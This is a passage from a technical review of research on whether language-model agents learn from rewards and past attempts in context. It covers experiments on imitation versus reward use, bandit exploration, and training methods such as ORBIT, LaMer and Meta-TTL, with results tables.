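Seeing the worst attempt made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average (e^0.416 ≈ 1.52). The rewards moved the model slightly towards the best attempt and away from the worst. The largest change from adding a reward was 0.474 − 0.416 = 0.058, which is 14% of 0.416. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mainly imitates.

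Other comparisons in the same table show larger effects of the reward. For the worst attempt, the difference between a true and a flipped reward is 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. Showing the best attempt without a reward raised the repetition rate by 0.7 points, and adding the true reward raised it by another 1.2 points, so by this measure the reward had the larger effect. All these rates are low, though, so the 14% figure is not a general measure of how much rewards influence models.

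The position of an attempt had a clearer effect. When the best attempt came last in the record, the model repeated it 13.2% of the time, compared with 3.0% otherwise, even though the attempt and its reward were the same. The model repeated one of the ten attempts in about 30% of its programs, whether or not it was told to try something meaningfully different. Setting every reward to zero lowered that rate only to about 27%.

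Models' tendency to imitate their earlier attempts could explain some cases where a record of those attempts doesn't help. Verma's smallest model solved fewer programming tasks when it saw its failed programs than when it started afresh, and a failed program in the prompt makes a similar failure more likely. Reflexion avoids part of the problem because it replaces the attempts with notes. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, a model that saw only such notes repeated an earlier program less often (about 12%) than a model with no record (16%).

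### Shuffled attempts

If a model learned from what happened in an attempt, scrambling the attempt should hurt its performance. Kwon and colleagues reordered the middle steps of ScienceWorld attempts and the middle lines of programs, and mixed lines from different programs until most no longer ran. Models did about as well with scrambled attempts as with intact ones. On MBPP, the average reward was 0.245 with the original attempts, 0.243 with shuffled ones and 0.251 with mixed ones. It fell to 0.122 when the attempts came from a different task.

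The test would be more convincing if the intact attempts had been good. The average reward was about 0.25, so most programs in the record were probably wrong, and shuffling a wrong program removes little useful information. In ScienceWorld, every condition had a negative average score, because a serious mistake can subtract up to 100 points. The agent averaged −42.2 with its own history and −43.0 with attempts from a different task, so the relevance of the record made no visible difference. These results could mean that the agent ignores the meaning of its record, or that the record contains little worth learning.

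### The same dispute about demonstrations

Kwon and colleagues see their results as a new case of an older finding. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 demonstrations in a prompt and replaced the correct answers with random ones. For example, a prompt might contain film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" by coin toss. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, each with two prediction methods, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, and the models still did much better than without demonstrations.

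Other changes lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the texts in the demonstrations with unrelated sentences, performance typically fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the ordinary method of prediction. The models evidently used the demonstrations to identify the kind of text, the allowed answers and the format. They could already tell a good review from a bad one. Min and colleagues say that whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. The models did not learn the connection between texts and labels from the prompt, but they used the prompt to become more accurate.

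In this comparison, an attempt corresponds to the text in a demonstration, and its reward corresponds to the label. In both cases, seeing relevant text helps the model, and incorrect rewards or labels do not hurt its performance much.

Later work limited the finding to some models and some kinds of false label. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels instead of randomising them, so that every positive review was called negative and vice versa. Small models ignored the flipped labels and relied on what they had learned in pretraining, while sufficiently large models followed the flipped labels. Large models could also learn labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) likewise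 found that flipped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly less accurate, as expected if the models use the labels.

Random labels follow no rule, so a model that pays close attention to them may reasonably fall back on its own knowledge. Flipped labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts this knowledge, so they show which of the two affects the model's answers more. Kwon and colleagues' flipped rewards are closer to flipped labels, and Qwen-3.5-9B behaved like the small models in Jerry Wei and colleagues' experiments. If the parallel holds, larger models should respond more strongly to flipped rewards.

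The parallel between labels and rewards is imperfect, because a label is the answer the model has to give, while a reward is a comment on an answer. A model that reads its old program can also often tell whether the program is correct, so a true reward adds no information and a false one is easy to dismiss. Kwon and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish a model that fails to understand the rewards from one that understands them but relies on its own judgement instead.

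### How far the challenge reaches

The six models were Qwen-3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen-3.5-9B, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test very large models, and they measured repetition only in Qwen-3.5-9B. The best models of late 2026 may well behave differently. On Learn2Play Bench, the complete record raised the best scores of Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, but not those of GPT-5 Mini. Monea and colleagues also found a large effect of size within the Qwen2.5 family, which reached 36% on the 77 categories with 0.5 billion weights and 79% with 72 billion.

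In ScienceWorld, the agent also could not think in writing. The prompt specified exactly one action and no explanation, and the harness cut off each reply at 32 tokens. To use a set of scores, an agent has to compare attempts and work out why one did better, which is hard to do without writing anything down. An additional result from Kwon and colleagues suggests that writing matters. When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a short thought before each program, it repeated the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%. Without the thought, the rates were 3.0% and 2.5%. The model was much more selective with the thought, but it may have judged the programs by reading them rather than by their rewards. Kwon and colleagues did not test this by repeating the condition with flipped rewards.

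Reasoning alone is unlikely to be the full explanation. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini reasoned before answering the programming tasks, but only 4 of their 120 pairs were reward-sensitive. Ties also affect that count.

The form of the reward also matters. When Kwon and colleagues replaced ScienceWorld's numerical rewards with words ranging from "failure" to "success", performance was noticeably worse with flipped rewards than with true ones. Monea and colleagues also used words and found that inverting the verdicts had a clear effect. A number such as 0.4 means little unless the model knows the range of possible scores, but the meaning of "failure" is clear without that information.

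Song and colleagues found an effect of rewards in ScienceWorld and Kwon and colleagues did not, perhaps partly because the two studies presented rewards differently. Song and colleagues wrote the reward after each action that earned it, while Kwon and colleagues gave the total for the whole episode. Song and colleagues also set the rewards to zero, which indicates to the model that everything failed, whereas removing them gives it no information. The studies used different models too, so the reason for the disagreement remains uncertain.

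### Bare scores and informative feedback

A bare score shows an agent how well it did, while informative feedback also shows something about why. For example, an error message may include the line that failed, or a game may display a message that a door is locked. The step-by-step scores in the Game of 24 lie somewhere in between. In one attempt with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4.1 began with 10 − 4 = 6 and received a score of 3. It then subtracted 6 from 13 and received a 0. The two scores indicate that the first step was good and the second ruined the attempt, which a single 0 for the whole attempt would not have shown. The first step could indeed have led to a solution, since 6 × (13 − 9) = 24.

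Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, compared several kinds of feedback. Eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made up to 20 attempts at each question while reading all their earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The table shows average accuracy in the best round on four of the six benchmarks:

| Feedback | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveBench (programming) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
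|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 80.0% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| The model's own criticism | 82.2% | 81.0% | 69.9% | 75.7% |
| Right or wrong only | 89.1% | 99.5% | 71.7% | 72.9% |
| Full test results | – | – | 75.8% | 74.5% |

The models clearly used verdicts in mathematics and science. The science questions are multiple choice, so a model can rule out an option each time it is told "wrong", and after a few rounds only the right answer remains. This is a simple use of a reward, but imitation alone would not produce it, because the model has to abandon its earlier answers.

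A verdict helps less when there are too many possible answers to eliminate. On LiveCodeBench, it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points over no feedback. Full test results did better than a verdict alone on both programming benchmarks, by a modest 4.1 and 1.6 points, and on LiveCodeBench the model's own criticism did better than full test results. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on LiveBench, accuracy was 71.9% with a verdict alone, 78.1% with full test results, and 81.2% with test results and the model's own criticism combined.

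Self-criticism can't supply facts the model lacks. On a test of searching for obscure information, most models did worse with self-criticism than with no feedback.

Tu and colleagues also gave the models constant false feedback. On the mathematics questions, o4-mini scored 91.1% with its own criticism, 83.3% when the harness always called its answers incorrect, and 73.3% when it always called them correct. GPT-5 mini lost at most 3.3 points, or one question out of 30. o4-mini, the weaker model, accepted the false praise and stopped checking, while GPT-5 mini apparently relied on its own work. When false rewards make little difference, it may be because the model is good at judging its own answers.

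Finally, they used GPT-5 to classify 6,630 cases in which a wrong answer became right, and it attributed 47.7% of the corrections to the feedback. Its classifications agreed fairly well with those of human raters on a sample of 100. But a plausible explanation for a correction is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the feedback.

The distinction between scores and feedback also affects how to interpret Kwon and colleagues' ScienceWorld results. Their record included the environment's reply to every action, even when the rewards were flipped or removed, and the shuffled attempts kept each action together with its reply. An agent could therefore have learned from the replies which actions work, without using the score. That would still be learning from interaction. Agents on Learn2Play Bench similarly discover hidden rules largely from the games' feedback. The challenge from Kwon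 and colleagues is strongest for single-step programming tasks, where the agent saw only its old programs and a numerical score.

### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

A decisive test would keep the attempts identical, change only the rewards, and use a task in which the model can't judge an attempt without its reward. The rewards should also sometimes contradict what the model expects. Kwon and colleagues say they did not fully explore this last case.

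The lever machine from the first section could provide such a test. Alongside the original version, in which the paying lever moves right after each win, researchers could build one in which it moves left, so that lever 4 follows lever 1. Suppose that both machines start with lever 1, and that the record contains the same seven pulls:

| Pull | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
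| Lever | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Coins if the paying lever moves right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coins if the paying lever moves left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both records contain five coins, so the total doesn't reveal the answer. The next coin comes from lever 2 on the first machine and from lever 4 on the second. An agent that learns from the rewards would choose a different lever after each record, while one that imitates its earlier pulls would choose the same lever after both. The second machine is the harder test if the model expects the paying lever to move from left to right, because it then has to use the coins to override that expectation.

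Researchers would need to repeat the test with many records, so that one lucky guess could not decide the result. They would also need to test models of different sizes, with and without written reasoning. They could also replace the coins with a message such as "the next lever is to the left", to measure how much informative feedback adds to a bare score. Monea and colleagues came close to this design by using meaningless category names, but their harness removed the wrong guesses before the model could learn from them. Song and colleagues used unseen abstracts and kept the failures in the record, but they did not include a condition with false scores.

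## Do models explore enough, and can training improve how they learn?

As with the lever machine, an agent has no evidence about options it has never tried. Researchers test exploration in its simplest form with bandits, named after slot machines. A bandit has several arms, each with a fixed chance of winning that the agent does not know. The agent can learn about an arm only by pulling it.

### The cost of settling too early

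Suppose that one arm wins 70% of the time and the other 40%. An agent that knew this would always pull the first arm and win 70 times in 100 pulls on average. Regret measures how far an agent falls short of that:

regret(T) = T × μ* − Σ μ(aₜ)

Here T is the number of pulls, μ* is the win rate of the best arm, and μ(aₜ) is the win rate of the arm the agent chose at pull t. Every pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 to the regret.

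A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average. If the better arm wins 70% of the time and the worse arm 40%, there is a 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% chance that the better arm loses its first pull and the worse arm wins its first. The better arm's average is then zero, and the worse arm's average can fall but never reach zero, so the learner never returns to the better arm. Over 100 pulls, it pulls the worse arm 99 times and, on average, wins about 30 fewer times than if it had always pulled the better arm.

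The true risk is higher than 12%, because both first pulls may lose, which has an 18% chance of happening. If the learner breaks ties at random, it then stays forever with whichever arm wins first. That is the worse arm in 4 cases out of 11, which adds another 6.5 percentage points to the risk.

Bandit algorithms avoid the trap by giving a bonus to arms they have seldom tried. The best-known one, upper confidence bound (UCB), pulls the arm with the highest value of

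average + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. Suppose again that the better arm loses its first pull, and that the worse arm wins five times in a row. After these six pulls, the worse arm scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 and the better arm 0 + 1.89 = 1.89, so UCB returns to the better arm. EvoTest's rule for choosing between agent configurations works in much the same way.

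The difference grows with time. A greedy learner stuck on the worse arm adds 0.3 to its regret with every pull, while UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) recounts that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in the long run.

### Language models as bandit players

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this kind of problem. In the main version, the model chose among five buttons. One button won 60% of the time, and each of the others won 40% of the time. Before each choice, the model was given a description of the problem and a history of its earlier choices.

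GPT-4 made 500 choices in each of 20 runs with the most basic prompt. In more than 60% of the runs, it chose the best button a few times and then never again. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure, and the greedy learner fails in the same way. Other combinations of model and prompt instead spread their choices almost evenly and never narrowed them down.

The only combination that worked well used GPT-4 with a hint to balance exploration with using what it knew, written reasoning, and a summary of the number of tries and average reward for each button in place of the raw history. GPT-4 then earned about as much as a standard bandit algorithm. The same prompt failed with the raw history. The harness had calculated the counts and averages for the model, which is easy for five buttons but much harder for a task in which the agent rarely meets the same situation twice.

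These models are now very old, and most of the GPT-4 configurations had only ten runs each, but later experiments found similar behaviour. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 played bandits with ten arms for 50 pulls. The smallest model (2 billion weights) tried 40% of the arms on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. When the models had to answer without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms. With 20 arms, even the largest model (27 billion weights) left more than half untried.

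The smallest model also copied past actions. When one action filled most of its history, it chose that action again 96% of the time, whatever the reward, much like the models that imitate their earlier attempts. The 27-billion-parameter model did this only 14% of the time, but it was greedy instead. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the problem, since the models' written reasoning was correct in 87% of cases, but in 64% of those cases they still took the greedy action.

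Schmied and colleagues then trained the models on bandits, using reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and the rewards that followed. The models explored more and their regret fell, but their strategies remained worse than the best algorithms, even though the right strategy for bandits is well known.

### More capable models on harder searches

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three search problems with traps instead of bandits. In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. In TreeSearch, some branches offer good rewards early and then level off, while others start badly and end much higher. In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets a series of true-or-false switches to satisfy hidden conditions, one of which counts far more than the others. The score is the best result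 the agent finds within a fixed number of queries, as a share of the maximum.

For each problem, JafariRaviz and colleagues also wrote a search program a few lines long. The one for HillSearch spends 80% of its queries on random points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, without extended reasoning, did worse than these programs on all three problems:

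| Problem | Queries | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 36 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| HillSearch | 48 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| TreeSearch | 36 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| TreeSearch | 60 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| MaxSatSearch | 36 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| MaxSatSearch | 48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

These figures come from one instance of each problem, but tests on 50 instances showed the same overall pattern. When GPT-5 mini reasoned first, its score on HillSearch with 36 queries fell from 0.85 to 0.61. Transcripts from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, show that it typically found a moderate hill and spent its remaining queries around it.

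One remedy was to divide the queries among several independent runs and keep the best result. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that this does not help an ideal searcher on their problems, but the models consistently did better with it, probably because a model that starts afresh is not tied to the first good result of its previous run. Replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals also helped.

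The comparison favours the simple programs because the same people designed both the programs and the traps. On many real tasks, an agent's general knowledge narrows the search before it starts. In *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), a classical algorithm, LinUCB, had lower regret than methods based on language models when rewards depended linearly on numbers. The language-model methods did better when the options had meaningful descriptions or the relationship was more complicated. Using the model only to estimate the value of each option, and leaving the choice to a bandit algorithm, generally worked at least as well as letting the model choose. Some of the models' disadvantage may also come from how they give their answers. *DORA Explorer* (2026) points out that a language model has to express its choice as text, so random sampling and malformed replies can affect the result.

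None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra finished ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, which would be hard to do without exploring efficiently. But even Claude Opus 5 varied its actions less than the selected students did on Learn2Play Bench's repeating games, so models may still explore too little, though the problem may be milder than before.

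### Exploring before the task arrives

If a model does not explore enough on its own, the harness can make it explore. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, gave agents a separate exploration phase on each website before any user task. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads a short description of the site and invents ten users with open-ended goals. One might want to see what happens after searching for a flight without choosing a date.
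2. An agent pursues each goal for up to 30 steps, with an instruction to try new actions.
3. After each action, a model compares the page before and after and writes down a rule, for example that clicking "Go" opens a calendar. The agent sees the rules collected so far, which helps it avoid repeating itself.
4. A reasoning model removes trivial and duplicate rules, and the harness adds the rest to the prompt for every later task on that site.

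Exploring one site costs about 7 million tokens, but the rules then serve all later tasks there. The test was WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites that the researchers host themselves. These are the success rates of GPT-4.1:

| Site | Tasks | Without exploration | With exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| GitLab | 180 | 48% | 45% |
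| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2% | 23% |

The increase from 2% to 23% amounts to only about ten more tasks out of 48. Success fell on the three largest groups of tasks. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that rules add little when a site works as expected, and that the longer prompt may even hinder the model. They report that overall success rose from 30% to 35%. Weighting the rates in the table by the number of tasks, however, gives averages of about 34% and 35%, so the overall benefit for GPT-4.1 may have been very small.

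The results for a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, are more consistent. Its overall success rate rose from 12% to 18%, or to 19% when it did the exploring itself. Its success rate on tasks involving several sites did not change. GPT-4.1 also improved, from 55.5% to 64.0%, on a test of calling software functions. Exploring in advance can therefore produce useful knowledge, but the agent still does not decide when to explore.

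### Training over many tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a model to make that decision. In an inner loop, the model adapts to one task over several attempts. In an outer loop, training changes the weights so that the model adapts better across many tasks. After training, the model still adapts to each task through the inner loop, but its weights no longer change.

An early version, RL² (2016), used a recurrent neural network, which carries internal values from one step to the next. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* that this internal memory carried out the inner loop by storing what the agent had found out about the current task. The name refers to a fast learning process inside the network, which the slower process of training creates.

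Two later methods replaced trial and error in the outer loop with imitation, and used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Algorithm Distillation (2022) runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and records everything it does. On the lever machine, such a record would begin with poor choices and end with long runs of coins. A transformer then learns to predict the next action from the record so far. To predict well, it has to choose better actions as the record gets longer, just as the original algorithm did.

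The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (2023) replaces the clumsy teacher with an oracle that knows the task's rules. Each training example contains some experience with a task and the best next action, which the oracle provides. For the lever machine, this would be a list of pulls and coins, together with the lever that pays next. The transformer learns to infer the right action from whatever evidence the list contains.

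Both methods trained new networks on narrow sets of tasks. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) applied the imitation approach to a language model that already had general knowledge. Training on near-optimal trajectories roughly halved the gap to the best possible performance on long tasks with fully visible states. But the model also received demonstrations of optimal play on each new task, so it had no need to explore.

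Their mathematical analysis helps explain why training matters even though the weights stay fixed afterwards. It starts from a bound that earlier researchers had proved for a very simplified model. Applied to decisions, the bound limits the average squared error in estimating an action's value to at most A/M + B/N², where M is the number of observations in the prompt, N is the number in each training example, and A and B depend on the task. Adding observations to the prompt reduces only the first term, because the second comes from how the model was trained.

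### ORBIT, step by step

ORBIT, the method in Lin and colleagues' study, trains a language model on its own repeated episodes, without demonstrations or a separate memory. Its five training games are rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a version of Blackjack. One round of training works as follows:

1. The model plays three episodes of the same game with the same hidden details, and its context window keeps the full record. The prompt tells it that the task will repeat and that it should use what it learned earlier.
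2. The run receives a reward R equal to the number of episodes the model won, from 0 to 3. Points within a game do not count, so no game dominates because it happens to award more of them.
3. The model makes four such runs from the same starting point. The advantage of each run is its reward minus the average reward of the four.
4. Training makes all actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely, and all actions in runs with a negative advantage less likely.

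Suppose that the four runs win 0, 1, 1 and 2 episodes. The average is 1, so their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and +1. The model learns from the best and worst runs, and the two average ones have no effect. This comparison within a group gives the algorithm its name, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each action, training tries to increase

min(qA, clip(q, 0.8, 1.28) × A)

where A is the advantage of the run and q is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The clip function limits q to the range from 0.8 to 1.28. An action in a good run earns nothing more once it has become 28% more likely, which keeps a few lucky runs from changing the model too much at once.

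Rewarding the whole run encourages exploration. If the run with two wins lost its first episode because the model was finding out where the mines were, every action in that episode would still receive an advantage of +1. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores each episode separately, would have scored that episode as a failure. However, a careless move in the same run gets the same credit as a useful one, and only averaging over many runs can correct this.

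Lin and colleagues also define regret over episodes as T × J* minus the expected total reward, where J* is the best average reward possible in one episode. The first term is fixed for a given task, so an agent that wins as many episodes as possible also has the lowest regret.

### What ORBIT achieved

The test used two games that were not part of the training. In Maze, the agent has nine steps to reach a goal and sees only the four neighbouring cells. In Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. After each guess, it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. Each game had 256 instances. With Qwen3-8B, success in the third episode was:

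| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The ordinary training used the same five games but rewarded single episodes. It improved results in Maze and slightly worsened them in Mastermind. With ORBIT, success rose from each episode to the next in both games, whereas the gains from ordinary training soon levelled off or shrank. The rise with ORBIT is good evidence of learning because each figure counts wins in only one episode and the task stays the same, so having more chances to get lucky would not produce it.

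The model trained with ORBIT also explored more. After losing the first episode, it reached an average of 4.69 new states, such as unvisited maze cells, in the second. The untrained model reached 1.64 and the model with ordinary training reached 4.11, so ordinary training accounts for most of the increase. ORBIT's much larger advantage in Mastermind probably comes from better use of what the model has already seen.

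After ORBIT training, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, matched GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort on the average of the two games. Across the three sizes tested, a larger model helped most in the third episode and least in the first, where the 14-billion-parameter model could even do worse. Larger models may spend more of the first episode gathering information, which would explain this pattern. But for the size comparison, Lin and colleagues reported the version of each model from training that did best in the third episode of the test games themselves. This makes the results look somewhat better than if they had chosen the version in advance. The match with GPT-5.2 may have benefited from the same choice.

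### LaMer and the value of reflection

LaMer, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, also trains over up to three episodes, but the run stops as soon as the agent succeeds. After each failure, the model writes a reflection, and training rewards the reflection according to how the next episode goes. Rewards in later episodes count for less:

credit = rest of this episode + 0.6 × next episode + 0.36 × the one after

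An action in the first episode therefore gets some credit for a success in the third, but more for an earlier success. Raising the discount from 0.6 makes early exploration more worthwhile, and 0.9 worked better in Minesweeper.

The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the best of four ordinary reinforcement-learning methods. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B on the same number of trajectories. Each figure is the share of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

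| Task | Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt but much better by the third. We would expect this from an agent that gives up some immediate reward to explore. Ordinary training would be the better choice for a user who needs the task done on the first attempt.

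These figures are weaker evidence of learning than ORBIT's, because they count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Ordinary training makes a model repeat almost the same actions on each attempt, so further attempts add little. LaMer keeps the model's behaviour more varied, and variety alone helps over several attempts. If all Minesweeper boards were equally hard, three independent attempts with a 44.1% chance each would solve 83% of them, more than LaMer did. Real boards differ in difficulty, so independent attempts would solve fewer than that. To find out how much the trained model learns from its failures, researchers would need to compare its results with what it achieves when it makes each attempt without seeing the earlier ones.

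The contents of the memory did matter. When agents trained and played with only their earlier trajectories, they solved 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts. With only their reflections, they solved 56.4%, slightly more than with both. Reflections alone were also best in Minesweeper and WebShop. Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern on Learn2Play Bench, where it did better with the complete record than with Reflexion. The model used here has 4 billion weights and may have more trouble finding the lesson in a long record. It had also practised writing reflections. Training took about twice as long as with ordinary methods, because each episode can't start until the one before it ends.

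### Training a model to write lessons for other tasks

LaMer's reflections help with another attempt at the same task. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) instead trains a model to write advice for tasks it has not seen. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the actor, attempts three or five tasks of the same type, such as fetching and heating objects in a simulated house. A second copy, the reflector, reads the trajectories and rewrites the actor's instructions. The actor then attempts new tasks of that type, once each.

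Training changes only the reflector. It writes several versions of the instructions, the actor repeats the previous tasks with each version, and GRPO reinforces the versions that lead to more successes. The reflector could therefore learn to write instructions that fit only those tasks. To discourage this, Shalev and colleagues prompt it to write instructions that will help with future tasks. They also tested the trained reflector on types of task that were not used in training.

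The trained reflector did better than the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the untrained one was also useful. On household tasks that involve cooling an object, the actor succeeded 13.3% of the time with its original instructions, 42.4% with instructions from the untrained reflector and 49.2% with those from the trained one. In one case, the trained reflector identified that the actor was failing to find a way to cool things and instructed it to look for the fridge.

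These success rates overstate how well the method would work in practice. Each run produced ten sets of instructions, and the published figure is the best set's score on the same tasks used to pick it. The trained and untrained reflectors both had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer. Even so, the 6.8-point difference on the cooling tasks is only about 1.4 standard errors.

### Learning better instructions for learning

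In *Meta-TTL*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026) leave all the weights unchanged and train only a meta-prompt, a set of general instructions on how to learn from experience. One model plays an episode, then a second model follows the meta-prompt to read the results and rewrite the first model's prompt. In most earlier methods, including Reflexion, researchers write such instructions by hand.

Meta-TTL improves the meta-prompt by trial and error. A language model reads a complete series of episodes, identifies what went wrong with the learning, and proposes a new version. The harness tests the new version on several validation tasks and scores each series with

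W-AUC = (1·J₁ + 2·J₂ + … + K·J_K) / ((1 + 2 + … + K) × J_max)

where J₁ to J_K are the scores of the K episodes and J_max is the highest possible score. Later episodes count more, so scores of 0, 50 and 100 out of 100 give 0.67, while the same scores in reverse order give 0.33. To stop one easy task from deciding the outcome, the harness measures each change relative to how much scores on that task usually vary. It keeps the new version if the average change is positive.

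On text adventures with six episodes each, the results were:

| Method | Games used in training | New games |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.195 | 0.228 |
| Reflexion | 0.173 | 0.241 |
| Meta-TTL's set-up with an untrained meta-prompt | 0.215 | 0.286 |
| EvoTest | 0.323 | 0.325 |
| Meta-TTL | 0.396 | 0.414 |

Gemini 3 Flash played the games, and GPT-5 did the rewriting in every method that needed a second model. GPT-5's training data may have included some solutions to these published games, but that would be equally true with the untrained meta-prompt, and the trained one still added 0.13 on the new games.

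The finished meta-prompts contain instructions that the earlier methods lacked. The second model has to check whether a failure happened because the advice was wrong or because the player ignored it, and to record the conditions under which a finding held. One meta-prompt also includes a rule about exploration, which is to "place uncertain tests where failure sacrifices as little reliable score as possible". That rule might have led the agent with the false note about the lever machine to test another lever.

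Lou and colleagues also compared this search with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-4B to rewrite the prompts. On the new games, training its weights with GRPO raised the score from 0.168 to 0.174 using 1,920 series of episodes, while searching for a better meta-prompt raised it to 0.232 using 350. Training a meta-prompt costs about $30 to $70 per benchmark, and a person can read the finished prompt. However, GRPO has difficulty training small models from few rewards, so the comparison may not hold for larger models.

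### How far the improvement transfers

ORBIT makes the boldest claim about transfer, because its test games were new to the model. But there was some overlap with the training games. In both Wordle, a training game, and Mastermind, a test game, the player has to find a hidden sequence from feedback about which symbols are correct and which are in the right place. This similarity alone can't explain the result, since ordinary training on the same training games made the model slightly worse at Mastermind by the third episode. Still, practising deduction over several rounds of Wordle gives a model a habit that is useful in Mastermind.

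Both test games also reuse the same maze or secret code across episodes, so an agent that succeeds once can replay the solution. In Mastermind, three episodes of three guesses amount to nine guesses at one of 120 codes. The agent has to remember its feedback and reason from it, but it does not have to find a rule that applies to a new case. On Learn2Play Bench, many models improved more slowly when the details changed between episodes, and ORBIT's results do not show how it would perform under such changes.

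Three episodes are also too few to show how long the improvement lasts. An agent that keeps every trajectory may use the record well while it is short but struggle with it after 20 episodes. The agent may also settle on a good solution in the second episode and stop looking for a better one, which would hardly lower its score in a test that ends after the third.

LaMer has been tested on new tasks that were closer to the training tasks. After LaMer training on four types of household task, the model succeeded on 81.0% of tasks of a new type, cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training. On another new type, moving two objects, it succeeded on 50.2%, compared with 36.0%. The rooms and available actions were familiar, so the model mainly had to combine known skills in a new way.

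Meta-TTL's advice also helped on new websites and in a new area of customer service, but less than in the text adventures. On two websites not used in its training, Meta-TTL scored 0.766, compared with 0.728 for the next best method and 0.694 for an agent that did not learn. The starting score was already high, which left less room for improvement.

Shalev and colleagues tried the largest change of environment, training reflectors on MiniHack, a set of small grid worlds, and testing them on the simulated household. The reflector trained on five attempts at a time beat the untrained model on four of six types of task. On tasks that involved heating an object, it raised success from 21.9% to 40.6%. The reflector trained on three attempts at a time did worse than the untrained model on all six types. Shalev and colleagues think the smaller batches contained too few successes to learn from. If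 so, even a minor training setting, such as the number of attempts a model reads at once, can affect whether it learns a general skill or a narrow habit.

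## Do agents keep improving over long series of related tasks?

In most of the experiments so far, an agent had between three and ten attempts at a single task. In ordinary use, an agent is more likely to face a long series of different but related tasks. Benchmarks from 2026 show that agents do improve over such series, but by much less than they could. Results differ on which form of memory works best, and the newest models seem to use memory considerably better than most models that researchers have tested.

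### Six series with something to learn

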